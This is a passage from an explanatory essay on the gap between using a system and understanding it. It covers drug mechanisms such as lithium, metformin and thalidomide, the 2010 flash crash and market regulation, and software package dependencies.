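*Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) lists five biochemical pathways that aspirin affects and concludes that its mechanism "is still unclear". This goes too far for clotting, where nobody seriously doubts the account above. The claim is stronger for inflammation, because salicylate, which is aspirin without the acetyl group, barely blocks the purified enzyme but reduces inflammation about as well as aspirin does. The lag between using a drug and understanding it can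 therefore end for one of its effects while continuing for another.

### Ether, lithium and metformin

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a man having neck surgery in Boston, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton separately found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it an animal needs. The rule holds for very different molecules, and it suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most specialists accepted some version of this explanation for decades. Then in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also inhibit a firefly enzyme, with no fat present, at roughly the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. This meant the rule could also be explained by anaesthetics acting directly on proteins.

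Researchers later traced much of the effect of two injected anaesthetics, propofol and etomidate, to the GABA-A receptor, a protein that quietens nerve cells. Mice with one altered building block in that receptor are much harder to anaesthetise with either drug. But ether and its inhaled successors act on many proteins, and 180 years after ether came into use, there is still no agreed account of how any of these drugs removes consciousness.

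Lithium came into psychiatry through a mistaken theory. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that a poison in the urine caused mania, and he injected guinea pigs with various components of urine. He used a lithium salt because it dissolved well. The animals became placid, possibly because lithium had made them ill, and in 1949 Cade reported that it had calmed ten manic patients. Biochemists have since proposed several targets, including two enzymes that pass signals inside nerve cells, but have not agreed on any. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst who now runs a small biotech company, said in a 2026 interview that the accepted explanation of how lithium works had changed during his career, but that this did not stop it working (Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*).

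The French doctor Jean Sterne reported in 1957 that metformin lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, and it became the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?* (Shaywitz, 2026) lists three rival accounts of how it works and describes little consensus among specialists. Metformin may change the bacteria in the gut, slow the first step of energy production in mitochondria, or activate AMPK, an enzyme that responds when cells run short of energy. The AMPK account looked strong until 2010, when researchers found that metformin still lowered blood sugar in mice whose livers had no AMPK. Many laboratory experiments have also used far more metformin than reaches a patient's blood, which makes the mechanism harder to identify. In 2025, 68 years after Sterne's report, another group added a further candidate when it found that low doses work in mice partly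 through a protein in the brain.

### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as an over-the-counter sedative. The company promoted it as unusually safe because even very large doses did not kill laboratory rodents. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for insomnia and morning sickness. In 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to babies being born with shortened or missing limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it that November. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom died. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had delayed its approval while she asked for more safety data.

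The detection lag was therefore about four years. Most doctors accepted within months that thalidomide was the cause. Lenz and others questioned mothers and established the dangerous period, roughly the fourth and fifth weeks after conception. Nobody knew how the drug did its damage, and the mechanism was hard to study because mice and rats given thalidomide have normal-looking young.

In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Tokyo found thalidomide's target, cereblon, which is part of a cluster of proteins that tags other proteins for destruction. They fixed thalidomide to tiny magnetic beads, washed the contents of human cells over them and identified what stuck. They then gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide can't bind to, and the embryos' fins and limbs grew almost normally despite the drug.

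In 2014 other researchers showed that a close relative of thalidomide redirects cereblon, so that it tags proteins it normally would not. The Tokyo team had thought thalidomide stopped cereblon from working, which was at best half right. In 2018 two American teams found that one of the proteins it tags is SALL4, which controls other genes in the embryo. People who inherit one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene often have limb defects much like those thalidomide causes, which is strong evidence that losing the protein matters. Small differences in the mouse versions of cereblon and SALL4 protect mice, which explains why the rodent tests had been so misleading. The theory may still be incomplete, because later experiments have implicated other proteins.

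Explaining thalidomide's birth defects took 53 years from the drug's first sale if we count to the discovery of cereblon's role, or 61 if we count to SALL4's. Doctors had found safer ways to use the drug long before that. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient who could not sleep because of painful inflamed sores, and the sores improved within days. The FDA approved it for that condition in 1998, on terms that required doctors and patients to register and women to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Setting these rules required knowing only that no embryo should be exposed to the drug, but their success depended on people following them. In Brazil, where leprosy is more common and controls were looser, more affected babies were born.

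In the 1990s, chemists at the American company Celgene developed the first new drugs from thalidomide without knowing its mechanism. They modified thalidomide and tested the resulting compounds on immune cells, which gave them lenalidomide and pomalidomide. Both have become standard treatments for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Because the mechanism is now known, chemists can check early on whether a candidate drug destroys SALL4. They can also build molecules that attach to cereblon at one end and to a disease-causing protein at the other, so that the cell destroys that protein. By 2025, one such molecule, vepdegestrant, had slowed some breast cancers in a large trial.

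Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative, but how it sedates is still poorly understood. Japanese researchers reported in 2020 that it sedates mice even when their cereblon protein can't bind it.

### How many drugs are unexplained?

Thalidomide and aspirin are well known for unusual reasons, so neither is good evidence about ordinary drugs. *Drug target ontology to classify and integrate drug discovery data* notes that the FDA does not require a drug's target to be known before approval. Its lists of approved drugs therefore include some that are unexplained. Estimates of the unexplained share range from about 1% to 30%, and most of that variation comes from differences in how people count.

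*How many drug targets are there?* (Overington et al., 2006), an early survey, assigned protein targets to about 82% of FDA-approved drugs, according to *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané et al., 2012). Drugs among the other 18% may still be well understood. An antacid, for example, neutralises stomach acid without acting on any protein.

Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found that 127 of the 1,382 approved drugs in DrugBank, a public database, had no listed primary target. They set aside 49 that were skin treatments, diagnostic agents, very large molecules or drugs that don't act on proteins. They used software to compare the structures of the other 78 with those of molecules whose targets were known, covering more than 2,500 targets in all, and then searched the literature. After that search and an update to DrugBank, only 13 drugs had no plausible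 target. Most of the missing targets were already in the published literature, but the database's compilers had not recorded them.

But identifying a plausible target is a low standard for understanding a drug, and sometimes the accepted target is wrong. Pharmacologists believed that benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors. When the team tested it, it hardly affected either. Anyone using the database to count explained drugs would have included it.

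Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016), in *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, assigned targets to all but 91 of 1,669 drugs. They started from the mechanism given on the label and turned to the literature if the label was ambiguous. If sources conflicted, they chose the most plausible account, and if the mechanism was still unclear, they assigned no target. The heart-rhythm drug dronedarone shows how much judgement this takes. Its label lists the mechanism as unknown. One earlier survey listed three proteins as its targets, one database listed a single potassium channel, and DrugBank listed 18 proteins without confirming any of them. None of these three sources included the channel that recent research had identified as the likely reason the drug slows the heart.

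Two newer figures are higher. Leeson, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *Target-based evaluation of 'drug-like' properties and ligand efficiencies*, found a protein target for about 70% of 2,028 marketed small-molecule drugs. Their rule, like Overington's, leaves out drugs that act on something other than a protein. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* sorted 583 FDA approvals from 2013 to 2023 by mechanism and classed 49 (8%) as unclear.

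| Survey | Drugs counted | Unexplained | What counts as unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overington and colleagues | FDA-approved drugs | About 18% | No protein target assigned |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, before their search | 1,382 | 78 (6%) | No target in DrugBank, after exclusions |
| Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues, after their search | 1,382 | 13 (1%) | No plausible target in DrugBank or the literature |
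| Santos and colleagues | 1,669 | 91 (5%) | No target of any kind, from label or literature |
| Leeson and colleagues | 2,028 small molecules | About 30% | No protein target in the ChEMBL database |
| *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* | 583 approved 2013–2023 | 49 (8%) | Mechanism classed as unclear |

Probably a few per cent of drugs lack even a plausible target. The share that specialists can't explain well enough to predict their effects in new conditions must be larger, but none of these surveys measures it. Scannell estimates that about 90% of drug projects fail in people after presumably working well in animals and cells, which is one sign of how large that share is. Nearly all drug projects now begin with a chosen target, so knowing the target evidently doesn't let a company predict much about how a patient will respond.

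New kinds of medicine can also widen the gap between using medicines and understanding them. The FDA had approved 27 treatments made of living human cells by February 2024, and Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues found that the official documents for at least four describe the mechanism as unknown. The trials could seldom have revealed the mechanism, because in 21 of the 27 every patient received the same treatment, and only two trials made a comparison relevant to it.

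### Drugs designed for a target

Companies have two main ways to look for a new kind of drug. In phenotypic screening, researchers try many substances on cells or animals and keep the ones that have the desired effect. In target-based discovery, they first choose a protein that they think drives the disease, then look for a molecule that acts on it. Target-based discovery therefore starts with a proposed explanation of how the drug will work.

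Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, found that 75 of the 259 drugs the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008 worked by a new mechanism. Fifty of the 75 were small molecules. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of these and target-based methods 17, although the industry had concentrated on targets in those years. Eder and colleagues (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, replied that target-based methods were too new to have shown their full effect. They extended the period to 2013 and credited those methods with 78 of 113 new kinds of drug. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because they counted drugs developed from compounds with known effects separately, which left only eight for phenotypic screening. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, went back 150 years and attributed only 9.4% of all small-molecule drugs to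 target-based tests. These figures are compatible if trial and error produced most older drugs but a shrinking share of recent ones.

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is the best case for the view that the lag between using a medicine and understanding it is disappearing. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. Later researchers found that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, joining two genes, BCR and ABL. The joined gene makes an enzyme that is always switched on and keeps the cells dividing, and by 1990 biologists had shown that the gene could cause leukaemia in mice. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, made a molecule that fits into the enzyme and stops it. In an early trial, imatinib brought blood counts back to normal in 53 of 54 patients on effective doses, and the FDA approved it in 2001.

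When some patients relapsed, researchers found that the enzyme in their cancer cells had changed shape, so imatinib no longer fitted. This was good evidence that the explanation was right, and chemists used the finding to design drugs that fit the altered enzyme. Imatinib's explanation lag is therefore about zero, but it took 41 years to get from the odd chromosome to an approved drug. Scientists still had to wait for an explanation, though they waited before patients took the drug.

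Companies can't always find a cause as simple as one faulty gene, and some patients can't wait for a cause to be found. The lag is therefore shorter partly because of the diseases that companies chose to work on.

### Scannell's objection

Scannell doubts that many of these explanations are right. In his interview with Lubroth, he called neat stories about drug targets "creation myths" and said some important drugs are "magic shotguns", which work because they act on many targets at once. When researchers run more and better tests on a drug, they tend to find that it binds to more proteins.

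The data on binding support him. *How Reliable Are Ligand-Centric Methods for Target Fishing?* found that approved drugs have an average of eight known targets, with a median of three. Sunitinib, a cancer drug, has 192 even by a fairly strict test. Showing which targets matter is harder. Antipsychotics, for example, bind strongly to many receptors, but Santos and colleagues list only a dopamine receptor and a serotonin receptor as the usual targets, because nobody has shown that the others help patients. Scannell points out that nobody has shown that they don't help, either. Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other antipsychotics don't, and Shaywitz notes that its mechanism is still disputed after more than 50 years, perhaps because it depends on several receptors together.

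In 2019, Ann Lin, Jason Sheltzer and colleagues tested more directly whether cancer drugs work by acting on their supposed targets. They used gene editing to remove the supposed targets of ten drugs in development from cancer cells. If the explanations were right, the drugs should have stopped working, but they killed the cells just as well as before. The team traced one drug's effect to a different protein. They had reason to suspect these ten drugs, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for approved drugs, but it shows that a company can take a drug into trials with the wrong explanation of how it works.

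Sometimes later research adds to an explanation of how a drug works more than it replaces it. Cancer researchers first thought that drugs against VEGF, a protein that promotes blood-vessel growth, starved tumours of blood. Later work suggested that the drugs also temporarily make a tumour's chaotic vessels more normal, which lets chemotherapy in. Scannell counts this as a changed explanation, while Shaywitz calls the original incomplete rather than wrong. The later finding matters in practice because a doctor who believed only the first explanation might expect the drugs to keep chemotherapy out.

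The meaning of "target" has changed too. In the 1960s James Black developed beta-blockers for angina by measuring how substances affected heart tissue. Pharmacologists then inferred the existence of receptors from such responses, and nobody had isolated the one that beta-blockers act on. By the 1990s a target meant a particular protein made by a particular gene. Beta-blockers therefore met the older standard of explanation when they went on sale, but did not meet the newer one until about 20 years later.

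Scannell also described a friend who had to present a project to a drug company's portfolio committee. Colleagues told him to replace his detailed maps of biological pathways with three or four boxes and a couple of arrows, because otherwise the board would not approve the project. If companies fund projects that have a simple account of the drug's target, most new drugs will come with one, and a recorded lag of zero will partly reflect committees' preference for simple explanations.

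Scannell's objection is weaker where there is independent evidence of cause, as there was for imatinib. Imatinib also acts on other proteins, which is why doctors use it against a type of stomach and bowel tumour too, but the relapses were strong evidence that its effect on leukaemia depends on one enzyme. Scannell accepts that the single-target approach may be right for viral infections and diseases caused by one gene. For those, the lag has probably shrunk a great deal, but there is little sign of this in psychiatry.

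### Lags that have not ended

Several of the best-known drugs have no end date, and the table below gives their lags so far.

| Drug | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | 1846 | Still running | 180 so far |
| Aspirin | 1897 | 1971 or 1995 | 74 or 98 |
| Lithium | 1949 | Still running | 77 so far |
| Metformin | 1957 | Still running | 69 so far |
| Thalidomide (birth defects) | 1957 | 2010 or 2018 | 53 or 61 |
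| Clozapine | 1972 | Still running | 54 so far |
| Imatinib | 2001 | Known before use | 0 |

Using the earlier date where there are two, the median lag for the three drugs whose mechanisms have been established is 53 years. Including the four whose mechanisms are still unsettled, the median is at least 69 years. Neither figure can be treated as typical of medicines, because these drugs were chosen because they are famous. Metformin's lag is known only to be longer than 69 years, and recording it as infinite would be wrong because someone may settle the question next year.

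The lags for drugs that have been explained can't show whether pharmacologists are getting faster either, because recent drugs haven't been around long enough to have long lags. A fairer test would compare drugs at the same age. For example, it could compare the share of 1950s drugs that pharmacologists explained within ten years of launch with the share for drugs from the 2000s. That would require knowing when pharmacologists explained each drug, but the surveys above record only whether a drug has a target.

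The share of drugs whose mechanisms are understood can rise even if no one works out how the older unexplained drugs work. Suppose doctors have 400 drugs, 100 of them unexplained, and companies then add 600 designed to act on targets that do account for their effects. The explained share rises from 75% to 90%, but the original 100 remain unexplained.

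## Can regulators explain what happens in high-speed markets?

Financial markets keep changing, because trading firms rewrite their programs and each program reacts to the others. Aspirin, by contrast, stayed the same for the 74 years it took pharmacologists to explain it. But computers log every order, so investigators can have a far more detailed record of a crash than anyone ever had of a burst boiler. In the United States, two agencies do most of the investigating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises trading in shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

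### Order books and speed

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the cheapest offers to sell a share are 200 at £10.01 and 600 at £10.02. Someone who wants 500 shares at once pays £10.01 for the first 200 and £10.02 for the rest, and the lowest selling price is now £10.02. A large order to be filled at once therefore moves the price even when there is no news, and moves it further when the book contains few offers.

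A market maker offers both to buy and to sell a share, and hopes to earn the gap between the two prices, here 2p. The market maker loses money if news makes the share worth £10.10 and somebody buys at £10.01 before the offer can be cancelled. Market makers therefore revise their offers constantly and try not to hold many shares. People did most of this work in the 1990s, and now computers do. High-frequency traders are firms that use computer programs to trade very often, hold what they buy only briefly and usually finish the day owning almost nothing. Some make markets, some profit by trading against other people's outdated offers, and many do both.

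Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) write in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that trading firms used to measure their speed in thousandths of a second and now use millionths (microseconds) or even billionths. A blink takes at least 100,000 microseconds, so nobody can supervise individual trades as they happen.

### Measuring the races

Much of this activity has a good explanation, and the theory came before the measurements. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that exchanges create races by handling messages one at a time. If the price of an American share-index future jumps in Chicago, every existing offer to sell a fund that tracks the same index becomes too cheap. Fast firms rush to buy, and the sellers rush to cancel their offers. Even if ten firms see the jump at the same instant and have identical equipment, the exchange must process one message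 first, and the firm that sent it takes the profit.

Researchers struggled to test this because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts, so they could see the winner but not whether anyone else had raced. The British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

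In these data, Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races a day for each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly later, but small random delays inside the exchange let it through first. A typical race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money. But races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

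Aquilina and colleagues also calculated what the races cost other investors. Race profits came to 0.0053% of the value of all trading outside races. The average cost of trading immediately, which economists call the effective spread, was just over 0.03%. The ratio of the two suggests that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. An exchange could end them by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and executing them together in an auction.

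This comes close to explanatory understanding as defined earlier, because it gives a mechanism and predicts what would happen under different rules. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found a similar pattern in American futures. High-frequency traders normally did about 34% of the buying that accepted somebody else's offer, but about 58% of it just before a price rise. The 17% comes from a calculation rather than a trial of the new rules. The estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide is shakier, since it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. Races are also much easier to explain than a one-off crash, because they happen every minute.

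### The crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a fund against a further fall in the shares it held. The E-mini is a future that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

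The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and it ignored price and time. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the fund had made one sale of similar size in the previous year. In that earlier sale, the fund took account of price and time, people did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes.

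A 9% rule is sensible only if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers, and it can also mean that the same few firms are selling to one another. If they pass 10,000 contracts around in a minute, the program responds by selling another 900. This resale became extreme in the last seconds of the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. It was a bit like the two Amazon booksellers whose pricing rules drove up the price of a biology textbook, but it involved many firms and took seconds.

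At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders and investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Other traders also bought futures and sold the matching shares, which kept the two prices in line but spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market in New York. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%. Buyers then withdrew or reached the limit of what they would hold. By 2:45:28 offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

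At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to act when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price more than six index points. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. Trading then reopened with an auction, the price steadied, and within about ten minutes the E-mini had returned to its level before the plunge.

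Many individual shares fell furthest after the pause. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Market makers had to keep some offer to buy in the order book, and a few had left token offers of one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real buyers had gone, automatic orders to sell at any price were matched with these offers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

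### Rival explanations

The two agencies' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. Their final joint report came out on 30 September, just under five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The staff blamed the fund's sell program in a market that was already nervous and short of buyers, and said fast traders' reselling had made the crash worse.

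Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how much they traded and how little they held. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, either in the days before the crash or on 6 May. Slower market makers never held more than about 1,500. So these firms could not have absorbed a 75,000-contract sale.

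They then tested whether the fast firms behaved differently in the crash. For each second, they related changes in the firms' holdings to changes in price, and found that the relationship hardly changed while prices fell, though it did change for the slower market makers. An earlier version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. Both findings can be true, because a firm that always sells quickly when its holdings grow does little harm on a quiet day but can deepen a crash. Shortly before the pause, the fast firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply.

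This agreement with the official account is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kirilenko and colleagues did the research while working for the CFTC, and the joint staff based part of their account on an early draft of the paper.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders that you intend to cancel. Prosecutors alleged that on the day of the crash, his program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that nobody would accept them. The CFTC argued that this contributed to the crash by helping to create an imbalance between sellers and buyers. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea did not establish whether his spoofing caused the crash, and he had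 switched the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao was to blame. They used a record of the E-mini order book that timed each change to the millisecond and covered ten price levels, including orders that never led to a trade. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up deep in the book in the hour before the crash. But in several days' data, they found that orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices, whereas experts for the government had found a significant effect.

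Neither side can fully settle this from the order book. Aldrich and colleagues admit that some firms' programs might have treated the deep orders as a warning and stopped buying. To find out, investigators would need to know how those programs worked in 2010, and outside researchers have no access to them.

The cause of the recovery is also disputed. The joint staff credited the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, arrived later and later from about the time the crash began. Once the reports were 90 seconds late, the system began to mark them as delayed, and prices started to recover just afterward. The labels may have reassured traders who had been seeing stale prices. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the joint staff had not considered data delays a primary cause. Because the pause and the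 labels came so close together, no one can tell from this crash alone which mattered more.

| Account | Main evidence | Main cause | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC–CFTC staff, 2010 | Trading records, order-book summaries and interviews | The fund's sell program in a thin market | Sarao's part in the imbalance |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade over four days, by account, to the second | Selling larger than fast traders would absorb | Orders that never led to a trade |
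| US authorities against Sarao, 2015 | His orders and messages, and expert analysis of the order book | Spoofing as one contributing condition | How other firms' programs responded |
| Aldrich and colleagues | Every order-book change to the thousandth of a second | Same as the SEC–CFTC staff | Who placed each order |

The official explanation is still the best supported, since two large data sets fit it and the case against Sarao depends on a disputed effect. But each suspected cause was also present on days without a crash. The fund had made a similar sale before, and Sarao spoofed on many other days. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages and nothing similar happened. Investigators can therefore list the suspected causes, but they can't say how much of each it takes to produce a crash.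 WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) concluded that nearly six years later there were still only theories. That is a fair description of what is known about the cause, though the sequence of events is well established.

### The Treasury market in 2014

On 15 October 2014 the market for US government bonds, one of the largest in the world, had a flash event. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news came out at the time of the swing. Since 1998 the yield had moved further in a day only three times, each time after a major policy announcement.

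Staff from five agencies, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report nine months later. Trading records that identified the firms showed the market getting thinner as prices moved. Banks offered worse prices, while high-frequency firms kept quoting but for smaller amounts. The staff found no single cause and nothing equivalent to the 75,000-contract sale, so they could describe how the swing unfolded but not what started it.

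### A record of every order

After the 2010 crash, the SEC wanted better data. For decades it had sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and later in electronic form. Some exchanges also kept their own audit trails, but combining them was slow and caused errors. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to follow every order for American shares and options from start to finish. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges reported in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal, that the system was complete.

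Meanwhile trading grew much faster than the SEC had expected.

| | Expected in 2016 | Actual or budgeted |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual running cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first 2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | About $1.61 |

The database therefore cost over four times as much as planned but handled more than ten times as many records, so each record cost less than half as much as planned. Options grew fastest, from about 8.8 billion price quotes on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, according to the SEC's staff. After some cost-cutting, the exchanges budgeted $156 million for 2026.

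The SEC has already used the data to reconstruct unusual trading. In January 2021, small investors helped drive up shares in the video-game retailer GameStop. That October, SEC staff reported that professional traders who had bet against the company and had to buy shares to limit their losses accounted for only a small part of all buying. Many commentators had attributed the rise mainly to those traders.

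Even so, the audit trail would not have settled the argument about 2010. It doesn't cover futures, which both the fund and Sarao were trading. Most firms need only keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, which is at least 5,000 times the usual winning margin in a London race. So although an exchange can put messages in order as they arrive at its own computers, investigators often can't tell which of two firms acted first. The database also doesn't record why a program acted as it did.

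On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail and rescinding the rule that created it. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) puts the intended savings at more than $100 million a year. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would hand over control, although they and the brokers would still report much the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

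Most of this dispute is about money and control rather than whether analysts can understand markets. A federal appeals court threw out the industry's funding arrangement in 2025, and the head of the American Securities Association called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". But the privacy dispute affects what analysts can learn. The SEC has removed investors' names and addresses from the database, so investigators who need to know who was behind an order must go back to the older request system.

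### Circuit breakers

Before the audit trail was ready, regulators added safeguards that don't require anyone to know why prices are moving. From June 2010 exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price. If a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody can normally trade them below $95 or above $105. If the shares stay stuck at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in them pauses for five minutes. A separate circuit breaker halts the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

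The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent American shares down sharply at the opening. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. About four-fifths were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, but the index fell only about 5%, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide breaker.

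Ordinarily, traders would have bought such a cheap fund and sold the shares it held. But many of those shares had not started trading yet or were paused, so nobody could be sure what the fund was worth. Traders also risked buying a fund and then being unable to sell it. The bands prevented a repeat of the one-cent trades of 2010, but the pauses probably kept some prices wrong for longer. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause and dropped the extra-wide bands at the start of the day.

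The market-wide breaker worked more smoothly in March 2020, when it stopped trading four times in eight trading days as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. China's breaker, introduced in January 2016, halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators then suspended the breaker.

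### Traders that learn

Investigators of the 2010 crash could read the fund's selling rule because people had written it, but a program that learns its own strategy may have no such rule to read. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put simple learning programs into a simulated market and rewarded each one for its own profits. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept profits high for all of them, even though they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

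Dou and colleagues found two reasons. When prices were fairly predictable, the programs learned to punish any rival that traded too aggressively. When prices were noisy, they abandoned aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses and never learned that these could be profitable. This matters to regulators because laws against collusion usually require an agreement, and the programs had made none. The researchers could find the reasons because they had built the market and could rerun it as often as they liked, which regulators can't do with a real market.

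Official findings so far are mostly warnings. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, but it did not report that any had done so. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data. European rules already require firms to record which algorithm made a trading decision. That record would help investigators find the right program after a crash, but they would still have to work out why it traded as it did.

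## Does anyone know what is inside the software in use?

A large program may contain millions of lines of code by thousands of authors, and usually nobody has read them all or can say how they work together. Many organisations don't have a list of the parts in their software. Ordinary software should still be easier to explain than a trading program that learns its own strategy, because people wrote its instructions, other people can read them, and computer scientists have a sound general theory of how programs run. Pharmacologists studying lithium have a harder problem, because they lack basic facts about how brain cells respond to it.

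### Packages inside packages

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages, which are ready-made code for common jobs such as sending email or handling dates. A package that a program needs is one of its dependencies. Most packages have dependencies of their own, which are the program's transitive dependencies. Many packages are open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code for free. The people who look after a package and approve changes to it are its maintainers, and many are volunteers.

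Suppose a developer writes an online ordering program for a bakery and lists five packages it needs. An installer fetches those five, then the packages those need, and so on until nothing is missing.

| Who names the packages | Packages named | Already on the list | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Those 5 packages (4 each) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Those 15 packages (3 each) | 45 | 20 | 25 |
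| Those 25 packages | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bakery now depends on 45 packages, and its developer chose five of them. If each package has four new versions a year, some part of the program changes about every two days.

In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) studied npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, using data up to April 2018. Anyone who installed an average package was implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and npm gave every package the full powers of the program it was part of, including access to files and the network. Up to 40% of packages depended on code with at least one publicly known security flaw. In 2016, the removal of one tiny package, left-pad, made a large share of npm's packages impossible to install.

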